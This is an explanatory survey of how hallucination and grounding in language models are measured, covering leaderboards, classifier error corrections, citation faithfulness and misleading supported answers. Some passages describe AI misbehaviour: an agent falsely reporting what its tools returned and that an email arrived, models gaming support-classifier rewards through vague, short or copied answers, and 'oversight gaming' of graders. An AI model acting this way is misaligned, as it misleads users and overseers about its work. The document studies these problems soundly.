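These error rates explain much of the disagreement between judges in the first version. If 85% of a model's answers were grounded, then at the error rates from the first test, Gemini 1.5 Pro would pass about 89% of the model's answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82% and GPT-4o 75%. On the public requests, the three judges passed 90%, 84% and 76% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers, respectively.

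Gemini 2.5 Pro led the second version's first results with 74.2%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. Both new judges come from companies whose models are in the ranking. If judges also favour other models from their own company, the change of judges may have slightly disadvantaged Anthropic's models, because the judges no longer include an Anthropic model.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

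Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported statements, ranks models by how often their summaries contain such statements. The newer version of its leaderboard, from late 2025, uses more than 7,700 private articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Each model summarises every article, with instructions to use only the article, infer nothing, and write at most 20% of the original length. Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary with one error counts the same as a summary with five.

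A model may also reply that it can't summarise an article. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately reports an "answer rate", the share of articles that the model summarised. Suppose a model would hallucinate in 5% of its summaries of 800 easy articles and 30% of its summaries of 200 hard ones. If it summarises everything, its hallucination rate is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. If it refuses all the hard articles, its rate drops to 40 out of 800, or 5%, although its summaries of the easy articles are no better. Readers could see from its answer rate of 80% that it had refused a fifth of the articles. Vectara's list of the 25 best models includes only those with answer rates of at least 95%.

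When the new version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. Several of the models with high rates are reasoning models. They may add more conclusions of their own, which the instructions forbid even when they are sound, or reword the article more freely and so cause more false alarms.

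Rates were also higher for long and complex articles. Vectara expected this because such articles are harder to summarise, but they are probably also harder to check. Without separate human labels for long and short articles, it is unclear whether the higher rates come from the models, the classifier or both.

Vectara's second method, FaithJudge, replaces the trained classifier with a language model judge that uses examples from a pool of human-annotated hallucinations. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that these examples substantially improve automated evaluation, which fits Seo and colleagues' earlier finding that worked examples help judges with borderline cases. FaithJudge has its own leaderboard, which covers question answering and writing text from data as well as summarisation. Its rates aren't interchangeable with HHEM's because the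 two methods use different judges and tasks.

### Agents' claims about their own work

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to search a database or send an email. When it finishes, it usually tells the user what it found and did. The evidence for those claims is the record of what the tools returned.

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up when the village bridge closed to lorries and email the date to the council. The archive search returns nothing, and the email tool returns "message queued". The agent then reports that the archive gives 1987 and that the council has received the email. The tool results support neither claim. The bridge did close to lorries in 1987, but the archive search didn't return that date, and a queued message may never arrive.

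Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, included a check of this kind in a test of office work. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes a workplace request, together with a list of the tool calls needed to complete it.
2. The agent works on the request and reports its results.
3. A judge model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tool outputs support the agent's claims.
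4. The judge also checks whether the agent made the right tool calls and rates how far it completed the intended sequence of steps.

The test covered one model, Kimi K2.5, and almost 5,000 requests from nine occupations. The model made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly and averaged 4.08 out of 5 for completing the work and 3.7 for grounding. In a second version, the requests left out important details, and a simulated user answered the model's questions. The model completed more of the work with this help, but its tool calls were less accurate and its claims less well grounded.

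An average of 3.7 doesn't show what share of claims were unsupported. Most reports could have had small faults, or about two-thirds could have been perfect and the rest given the lowest rating. The difference would matter to a user, who might tolerate a vague detail but not an invented email. Kimi K2.5 also wrote the requests and simulated the tools, so results might differ with real tools, which can fail in less predictable ways.

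### What the classifier's errors do to the score

Suppose an evaluation reports the share of a model's claims that a classifier labels unsupported. Let the classifier have a true-positive rate of 0.89 and a true-negative rate of 0.67, the approximate rates of the two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested. If 10% of the model's claims are unsupported, the classifier flags two groups of claims:

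- 67% of the unsupported claims, which is 0.67 × 10% = 6.7% of all claims
- 11% of the supported claims, which is 0.11 × 90% = 9.9% of all claims

The reported rate is therefore 16.6%, and only 40% of the flags (6.7 out of every 16.6) are right. The same calculation gives the following results for other models.

| Claims that are unsupported | Reported rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
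| 0% | 11.0% | 0% |
| 5% | 13.8% | 24% |
| 10% | 16.6% | 40% |
| 20% | 22.2% | 60% |

If one model makes half as many unsupported claims as another, its measured rate of unsupported claims is only slightly lower, at 13.8% instead of 16.6%. Even a model that made no unsupported claims would have a measured rate of 11%.

If the classifier's error rates are known, simple algebra can recover the actual rate. Let u be the share of claims that are unsupported and r the reported rate. Then

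r = 0.67u + 0.11(1 − u) = 0.11 + 0.56u

and therefore

u = (r − 0.11) / 0.56

A reported rate of 16.6% is corrected to (0.166 − 0.11)/0.56, or 10%. In general, the formula subtracts one minus the true-positive rate from the reported rate, then divides by the sum of the true-positive and true-negative rates minus one. If a classifier guesses at random, those two rates add up to one, so the formula would divide by zero. No correction is possible in that case because random labels contain no information about the model.

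The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 independent claims, the 95% interval around a reported 16.6% is about 2.3 points either way. Dividing by 0.56 widens that to 4.1 points, so the interval around the corrected estimate runs from about 6% to 14%.

Small mistakes in the error rates matter even more. The same reported rate would imply that 14.6% of claims were unsupported if the classifier's true-positive rate were 0.92, but only 4.9% if it were 0.86. An error of three percentage points in one rate can change the estimate by about five percentage points.

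The second version of FACTS Grounding shows that one pair of error rates can't always correct a whole ranking. It scores whole answers, and on the test set its two judges together passed an average of 78% of grounded answers and 42% of ungrounded ones. If those rates held for every model, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2% would mean that about 90% of its answers were grounded. But o3's score of 36.2% is below 42%, so the same calculation gives a negative share. Disqualified answers might explain some of this, but the judges' error rates almost certainly differ between models.

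### A ten-claim answer and live filtering

When a single flagged claim fails the whole answer, the classifier's errors add up quickly. Suppose the classifier passes 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. An answer with ten supported claims then passes with probability 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim passes with probability 0.89⁹ × 0.33, or about 12%.

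In practice, errors probably aren't independent, because a confusing document can cause several false alarms in the same answer. If false alarms cluster this way, more of the fully supported answers would pass. In the extreme case, where all the false alarms fall on the same few answers, 89% would pass.

The classifier's errors matter for live filtering, where it checks an answer before the user sees it. If these errors are independent, a filter that blocks every answer with a flagged claim would block 69% of fully supported ten-claim answers. Deleting only the flagged claims would remove less text, but it would still delete an average of 1.1 supported claims from each of these answers and leave a third of the unsupported claims in other answers.

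A product that filters answers also has to work quickly and cheaply, which favours small classifiers over large judge models. Vectara sells HHEM for use in such products, along with a tool that corrects hallucinations. In *HHEM 2.1*, Vectara claims that the classifier detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both now old models.

### Classifiers with equal accuracy and different conclusions

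In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined what happens when researchers use imperfect classifiers to compare models. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on the development set of LLM-AggreFact. They split one of its eleven datasets, RAGTruth, into its four original parts, for a total of 14.

The two best classifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, had similar average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. To see whether they flagged the same claims, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both flagged by the number that at least one flagged. This share was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine. If each classifier flagged 150 claims and 100 of them were the same, the share would be 50%. A developer who reads flagged claims to find out what a model gets wrong could therefore reach different conclusions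 depending on the classifier.

The two classifiers also differed in strictness, as Jev and Astra did. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo correctly labeled 68% of supported claims and 53% of unsupported ones, while the rates for the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck were nearly the reverse. If 20% of a model's claims were unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would label about 36% of all its claims unsupported, and a classifier with exactly the reverse rates would label about 51% unsupported.

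Godbole and Jia compared the error rates that classifiers reported for each system with those from human labels. On a set of interview summaries, all five classifiers had balanced accuracies between 68% and 72%. Three reported too few unsupported claims for every system that wrote the summaries, and the other two reported too many. GPT-4 Turbo's estimate for one system was 12.9 percentage points too low. When one unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, its worst estimate was 29.8 points too low. On RAGTruth, the classifiers consistently reported too many errors, so a developer can't assume that a classifier will report too few errors, or too many, on new material.

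These mistakes can make a task look nearly solved when it isn't, or the reverse. They may also be unfair to some models. On recent news articles, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the room for improvement by 7.3 points for small models and by only 0.8 points for large ones, which exaggerated the difference between them.

Godbole and Jia next tested whether classifiers could tell which systems were better. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference and whether the classifier's labels did. On the eight datasets with enough systems, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about 26% of pairs and the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck about 20%. The classifiers either found a difference that the human labels didn't show or missed one that they did, but none rated a system significantly better when the human labels showed it was significantly worse. However,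 most pairs were too similar for the human labels to separate, so there were few chances for such a reversal.

### Copied words and distant facts

Some of these errors occur because classifiers rely on shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured what share of the two-word sequences in each claim also appeared in the document. Suppose a leaflet contains the words "the bridge closed to lorries in 1987". Five of the six two-word sequences in the unsupported claim "the bridge closed to lorries in 1978" match the leaflet. The leaflet supports the claim "Heavy vehicles lost access during the late 1980s", but none of that claim's sequences match.

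The classifiers were worse at detecting unsupported claims that shared many word sequences with the document. In summaries and long answers to questions, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most overlap. They also rejected more supported claims when the wording differed from the document's. A model that copies long passages and makes occasional small errors may therefore get a better score than an equally accurate model that writes in its own words.

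Splitting documents into chunks caused another bias. Godbole and Jia ran the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on whole documents and then on chunks of 500 tokens. With chunks, it labelled claims in long documents as supported 6% less often. The change was largest for claims whose wording matched several parts of the document, like the claim that combined two pages of the bridge leaflet. On eight of eleven datasets, more than 10% of these claims changed from supported to unsupported, while changes in the other direction were always below 5%.

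Godbole and Jia acknowledge that they treat the human labels as correct. Seo and colleagues later found faulty labels in these datasets, and those may account for some of the apparent errors. The five classifiers also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on shared words.

### Correcting the score with human labels

Godbole and Jia tried three ways to correct reported rates, using the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck and six systems from RAGTruth. For each system in turn, they used human labels for its claims to adjust the classifier, then tested it on the other five systems. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the estimated error rates and the human ones.

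| Method | News summaries | Answers from web passages | Recent news summaries | Text from business data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.9 | 14.4 | 3.0 | 15.4 |
| Formula based on the two error rates | 15.3 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 26.9 |
| Threshold that best matches the human rate | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Threshold with the highest balanced accuracy | 14.8 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 19.3 |

The correction formula derived above helped on only one of the four tasks. It does worst when the labelled system makes few mistakes, because the estimated true-negative rate then depends on a handful of unsupported claims. With ten such claims, a different label on one of them changes the estimate by ten points. When Godbole and Jia set the correction using only the system with the fewest errors, the formula's average error on news summaries reached 65.6 points. They advise against doing this.

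The most reliable method was to choose the threshold that brought the classifier's reported rate closest to the human one. At that threshold, false alarms and missed errors roughly cancel in the total, though individual labels don't become more accurate. Classifiers that return only a label have no threshold to adjust, so the formula is the only correction available.

Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four tasks. Balanced accuracy gives unsupported claims half the weight even when they are rare. Suppose 8% of claims are unsupported, and a new threshold raises the share of unsupported claims correctly flagged from 67% to 80% but lowers the share of supported claims correctly accepted from 89% to 80%. Balanced accuracy improves from 78% to 80%, but the reported rate of unsupported claims rises from 15.5% to 24.8%, further from the actual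 8%.

Godbole and Jia also make recommendations for people who build or use classifiers:

- Report the true-positive and true-negative rates separately, along with the error in each system's estimated rate.
- Check the classifier against human labels on new material before relying on it.
- Include claims with both high and low word overlap, and claims that combine distant parts of a document.
- When claiming that one model hallucinates less than another, check the classifier on claims from both.

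The last recommendation is particularly important when training has changed one model's style. If the classifier tends to wrongly mark paraphrases as unsupported, that model's score could rise merely because it now copies more from the evidence.

### Training a model to raise its score

Developers can also use support labels as a training reward, so that the model learns to write answers that the classifier marks as supported. Jacovi and colleagues note that further training can make a model more factual but can also reduce its creativity and novelty. The scoring rules also allow a model to raise its support score in several ways without making fewer mistakes per claim.

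One way for a model to raise its score is to write less. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are unsupported and the classifier flags 13.8% of all the model's claims, as in the earlier table. If errors are independent, a three-claim answer has a 64% chance of passing with no claims flagged, and a ten-claim answer has a 23% chance. A model rewarded for passing would learn to give three-claim answers, even if users needed the other seven claims.

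Vague claims are also safer than specific ones. More documents would support "The bridge has had some restrictions" than "The bridge closed to lorries in 1987". Copying helps too, because the classifiers that Godbole and Jia tested tended to accept text that closely matched the document and reject paraphrases. A model could also learn to add empty sentences, such as an assurance that the answer agrees with the document. Sentences of this kind raised the scores that several scorers gave in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests.

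The evaluations already described partly protect against these shortcuts. FACTS Grounding disqualifies answers that don't address the request, which discourages short and vague answers to the extent that its judges detect them. Vectara publishes each model's answer rate and average summary length, so readers can see whether a low hallucination rate comes with many refusals or very short summaries. Somerstep and colleagues score agents on completing the work as well as on grounding, so an agent that does nothing and accurately reports this would score high on grounding but low on the work.

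The same measures could form part of a training reward, but training could then teach the model to exploit their weaknesses as well. A reward for length might encourage padding, and an eligibility judge that misses most evasive answers would let the model stay evasive. None of these measures directly discourages copying. Vectara's limit of 20% of the article's length prevents a model from returning the whole article, but not from copying a few sentences.

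Training can also make the correction formula useless, because a model that learns which unsupported claims the classifier accepts will change the classifier's error rates. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are unsupported both before and after training, but the classifier's true-negative rate drops from 0.67 to 0.34. The model also copies more, which raises the true-positive rate from 0.89 to 0.95. The reported rate of unsupported claims then falls from 16.6% to 7.9%, and putting 7.9% into the old formula gives an impossible −5.5%. A developer would need new human labels, or at least a classifier not used in training, to find out whether the model had improved.

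OpenAI checks its models' written reasoning for a more general form of this problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. The check would miss a model that had learned to copy or stay vague without mentioning the grader. The system card also reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

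### The changes to GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. A table in the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a rate of 4.2% for the model on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures changed twice within about a day. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced the changes using archived copies of the page.

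| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm to 3:11 pm | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 pm | 2% | 9.4% |
| By the evening of 4 September | 4.2% | 12.2% |

An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson added that the company had made "fixes" so that the numbers were its best estimates. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the hallucination rate in particular changed and then changed back. A variation of a few points is also large compared with a rate of 4.2%.

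The change from 4.2% to 2% could be chance if the test had few items. With 240 items, these rates would mean about ten errors and five, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,400, they would mean about 100 and 50, which would suggest that the model, the test or the grading had changed. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of items.

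It is also unclear what the benchmark counts as a hallucination. The announcement lists it under "Alignment" and separately describes a test of whether Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities, which OpenAI says Astra is three times less likely to do than GPT-5.6 Sol. The two are probably the same benchmark, since the ratio of the benchmark scores, 12.2 to 4.2, is 2.9, but the announcement doesn't confirm this. If they are the same, the rate has little to do with how often Astra adds unsupported claims to a summary, and comparing it with Vectara's 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would be meaningless.

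To interpret such a rate, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of (such as claims, answers or conversations), what evidence the grader used, and how often the grader makes each kind of error. A classifier that wrongly flagged 11% of supported claims would be very unlikely to report a rate as low as 4.2% for any model, so this grader, if it judged claims, must have been more lenient, more accurate or both. Readers could tell how many hallucinations it missed only if they knew its true-negative rate on Astra's outputs.

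Scores also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI states under the announcement's tables that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers. For a test where lower is better, it is unclear whether OpenAI chose the highest rate or the best result. OpenAI also warns in the system card that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its graders, datasets and policies change.

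Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes to scores are common, partly because an automatic judge can give different labels to the same answers. He would like companies that revise a score to publish what changed in the test. For Astra's hallucination rate, OpenAI would have to state whether the 2% came from a different model version, different test items or a different grader, and why it went back to 4.2%.

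## Whether a supported answer is a true answer

Suppose a support classifier passes every claim in an answer. A reader who concludes from this that the answer is true and not misleading is relying on four premises:

1. Every label is right, so the evidence does support each claim.
2. What the evidence states is true.
3. The evidence is current and leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion.
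4. Splitting the answer into claims lost none of its meaning.

The premise about omissions matters even when everything in the evidence is true, because support is looser than logical entailment. A true text can therefore support a false claim. In the earlier example, "Most of the passengers survived" supports "some died", but it would also be true if all of them had survived.

The premise that every label is right often fails for long answers. If 10% of a model's claims are unsupported, and the earlier classifier passes 89% of supported claims and 33% of unsupported ones, about 4% of the claims that pass are unsupported. If claims and errors are independent, an answer whose ten claims all pass has only a 67% chance of being fully supported. The other premises can fail even if every label is right.

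### False evidence

The claim that the bridge opened in 1911 is false, but it passes a perfect support check because the leaflet gives the same wrong date. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in GopherCite, an early model that cited evidence for its answers. They tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions, and concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

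Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, studied what models do when a document contradicts what they remember. For Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions, their procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model seven paraphrases of a question, with no evidence, to see how consistently it answers.
2. Change one detail in its answer, such as the number of episodes in a television season from 23 to 15.
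3. Write a short passage that supports the changed answer.
4. Show the model the passage and have it choose between its remembered answer, the changed answer and "uncertain".

The first step gives a score for the strength of the model's memory. If the n answers fall into groups of matching answers, and group i contains Nᵢ of them, the score is

S = Σ (Nᵢ/n) log(Nᵢ/n)

Seven matching answers score 0, the maximum. With natural logarithms, six matching answers and one that differs score −0.41, and seven answers that all differ from each other score −1.95.

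All six models kept their remembered answer more often when their memory was stronger. GPT-4, which had strong memories for these questions, kept its remembered answer on almost half of them. A support classifier given only the planted passage would mark those answers unsupported and pass the ones that GPT-4 changed to match the passage. A model that resists misleading passages would therefore get a lower support score than one that always adopts the passage's answer.

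Several paraphrases of the same false evidence persuaded the models more than exact repetition or added detail did. A false report that many websites have rewritten might have a similar effect, and each version would also give the classifier a passage that supports the claim. The models date from 2024 or earlier and chose from three fixed options, so the rates may differ for current models writing freely.

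### Outdated and one-sided evidence

Suppose the council reopened the bridge to lorries some years after printing the leaflet. "The bridge is closed to lorries" would then be false, although the leaflet supports it. "The bridge closed to lorries in 1987" would still be true, but a lorry driver who read it would probably take another route.

*DREAM* (2026) tests for this kind of error with 15 pairs of claims. Each pair has a true claim with a reliable source and a false claim with a page that supports it. One false claim relies on a 2019 study that put the illicit share of Bitcoin transactions at 46%, whereas current data put it below 1%. The test mixes true and false claims in different proportions. A check that only compares each claim with its page should give every mixture the same score, even one where all 15 claims are false.

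In their definition of attribution, Rashkin and colleagues evaluate each sentence of an answer as of a particular time. A source that dates George Harrison's death to November 2001 supports "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" in 2021 but not in 2010. Specifying the time settles what words like "ago" and "now" mean, but it doesn't require the source to be up to date.

Evidence can also be current and accurate but one-sided. The Australian policy documents on e-cigarettes described earlier emphasised harm far more than the British ones, although both drew on much the same research. An answer based on the Australian documents and one based on the British documents could both have every claim supported and still give readers very different impressions of the risk.

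Giving the classifier both sets of documents would not necessarily help. A claim's score is usually the highest it receives from any one passage, so passages against the claim can't lower it.

### True facts about different people

Splitting an answer into claims can hide that the claims are about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley, written by Llama 2 13B, that says he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to another Dick Hanley, known for American football. A reader would think the biography described one man. Wikipedia supports every claim in it, though, so it scores 100% on FActScore, a widely used measure of the share of atomic claims that a knowledge source supports.

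To find out how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia that several people share (4.6 on average). They gave each model five Wikipedia passages retrieved for a name and told it to write a biography using only those passages. The passages' titles often identified the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", so the models usually had some help telling people apart.

D-FActScore, a corrected version of FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group against that page alone. One biography of John Hemming, which combined facts about three men, scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

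Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would distinguish | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 leads Tulu 2 by 2.9 points on the original measure but trails it by 4.8 points on the corrected one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama 2 was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept its individual claims accurate. Tulu 2 copied less but was better at not mixing up people who share a name. Both models date from 2023. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so biographies of people with unusual names should have far fewer errors of this kind.

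Many systems rewrite claims so that they stand alone, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Replacing "he" with "Dick Hanley" produces "Dick Hanley died in 1970", which is true of one of the two men. The rewritten claim has to make clear which man the biography seems to describe. Neither man's page would support "Dick Hanley, who was born in 1936, died in 1970".

### True events in a misleading order

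Splitting can also remove the connection between two facts. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so if the splitter drops "because", a false sentence becomes two supported claims.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from errors of this kind. In its main example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it appears to have provoked the violence.

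The benchmark has 1,303 source texts, which are television transcripts and passages from books, each with an accurate summary. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a sequence of events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to present each event as happening after the ones before it. The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order, from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest. Two annotators checked 200 of the misleading summaries. At every level, they judged that at least 96% had changed the meaning and at least 98% had kept the events intact.

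The table shows how well each method separated accurate summaries from misleading ones. The score is the percentage chance that a method rates an accurate summary above a misleading one, so guessing would score 50.

| Method | What it checks against the source | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims | 50.5 |
| SummaC, two versions | Sentences | 51.6 and 55.9 |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6 |
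| GPT-4o-mini | The whole summary | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.3 |

FActScore, which splits the summary into the smallest pieces, did no better than guessing. The same model did better when it read the whole summary. Splitting helped in the earlier French experiment with damaged answers, but the errors there were mostly wrong details within claims, while the errors here are in how claims relate to each other.

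DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims and computes

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here α is the share of claims that are about events, E and D are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that the source supports, and O is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a summary has eight event claims and two descriptive ones, all supported, but 10% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. Its score is still 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. Reversing one pair of events can shift blame to the wrong person, but it barely changes an average over all pairs. This may be why DoveScore did no better than GPT-4o-mini alone at the hardest level (57.9 against 58.6).

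All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger judge might do better with whole summaries. Another solution would be to state the order of events as a separate claim, such as "Amy's outing with John came before the violence", which the source contradicts. The classifier would still have to notice the contradiction, and in the earlier tests by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 identified reversed causes and sequences less often than any other error.

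An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a council report states that an inspector found cracks in a bridge and engineers repaired them a month later. The answer "An inspector found cracks in the bridge" is true and supported, but it suggests that the bridge is unsafe. Annotators following the rules of Rashkin and colleagues could reject it for omitting important context, but a classifier that checks only the stated claim would not detect the omission.

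### Unsupported claims that are true

The bridge does cross the river, although the leaflet never mentions a bridge. It would be a mistake to conclude that the claim is false just because the leaflet doesn't support it.

*PageRecall* (2026) gives some figures for how often unsupported answers are right. It checked a system's answers to questions about documents against the raw text of the pages each answer cited.

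| Type of question | Supported answers that were correct | Unsupported answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 22 of 25 (88%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Free-form | 8 of 14 (57%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |

With so few answers, chance could easily explain both differences. The multiple-choice results still show that a system can often be right without support from the pages it cites. It may have known the document from training, or worked out the answer from the options. Withdrawing every unsupported multiple-choice answer removed 15 correct answers and only one wrong one, which reduced accuracy from 90% to 54%.

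An unsupported label is a good reason for doubt when the evidence would probably have mentioned the claim if it were true. Suppose a claim has a 90% chance of being true before checking (odds of 9 to 1), and the evidence never supports false claims. If the evidence would support the claim with probability a when it is true, an unsupported label multiplies those odds by 1 − a.

Perhaps one leaflet in five about a river bridge mentions the river, so a is 0.2. The odds fall to 7.2 to 1, which still gives the claim an 88% chance of being true, so the label hardly matters. If the claim is instead that a patient takes a certain drug, and the evidence is a hospital record that lists 95% of the drugs patients take, a is 0.95. The odds then fall to 0.45 to 1, a 31% chance, so a doctor who sees the same label should check whether the patient takes the drug.

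The label is also a serious warning when the answer presents the evidence as its source. If the leaflet doesn't mention a river, "According to the leaflet, the bridge crosses the river" is false, even if the bridge does cross it. An agent's claim that it sent an email is similar, because the tool record should show the email. Exact figures and quotations are also more suspect when unsupported, since a model is less likely to get them right from general knowledge or by a lucky guess. If the evidence contradicts the claim, how much to doubt the claim should depend on how reliable the evidence is, but a two-label classifier doesn't distinguish contradiction from missing support.

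### Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited passage can support a claim even if the model didn't use the passage to produce it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer without using any document, then cite a passage that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They define a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement.

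Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model trained to cite documents. The model answered questions from five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

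These percentages need to be compared with the rates when nobody adds a phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model. For passages that the first answer had cited for something else, it counted citations anywhere in the new answer. The model cited these passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the added phrase and in every case without it, so the phrase did not cause the high rates. It may not have caused the 55% for Command R+ either.

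Adding words to a passage moved the model's citation to it for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web text. The comparison rate for relevant passages that the model hadn't cited was zero. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead. Three versions of the model trained to give correct answers did no better, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more.

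This shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words, but it doesn't show whether the answer came from memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that by replacing a date everywhere in the passages with a false one and asking the model again. The answer came from the passages if it gave the false date, and from memory if it gave the original. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims taken from the passages.

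The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it was 8.5% when the false date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off.

Abbas and colleagues also found that entailment models couldn't tell claims from memory apart from claims based on the passages. They argue that this is unavoidable, because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That is true when the passages are unaltered and contain the same fact. But in this experiment, the cited passages no longer contained the date in the answer, so an accurate support classifier should have rejected the claims from memory. The result also shows that these entailment models failed to detect mismatched dates.

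If a passage supports the claim, a reader may not care whether the model used the passage. Whether it did matters more when sources change or contradict each other. A company that updates its refund policy expects its chatbot's answers to change too, but they won't if the model answers from memory. If two passages contradict each other, a model can cite the one that matches its memory and leave out the other. Every claim will pass the support check, but the reader won't know about the conflict.

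### Whether the model believes its answer

The altered dates also produced a result that Abbas and colleagues hadn't planned for. About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers contained the false date from the passages, the date the model had learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. Only one answer from the four smaller Qwen models did this.

A passage that gives a false date supports an answer that repeats it, whether or not the model represents the date as true. If the answer doesn't dispute the date, nobody can tell from the answer alone which is the case.

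Asking the question without the passages, as Li and colleagues did, can show whether the model learned a different date in training, but not whether it treated the passage as a correction or only followed an instruction to use it.

Support checks can penalize an answer for pointing out a conflict with its source. "The leaflet gives 1911, but the bridge opened in 1912" is true and more useful than repeating the leaflet's date. But a strict check would mark the whole answer as ungrounded because its second half contradicts the leaflet.

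### Trusted evidence and the least that a pass shows

Rashkin and colleagues made the check much easier by leaving factuality aside. Two people who disagree about when the bridge opened can still agree that the leaflet gives 1911, and anyone who distrusts the leaflet knows which document to question. Rashkin and colleagues also point out that a system can choose sources based on how trustworthy they are.

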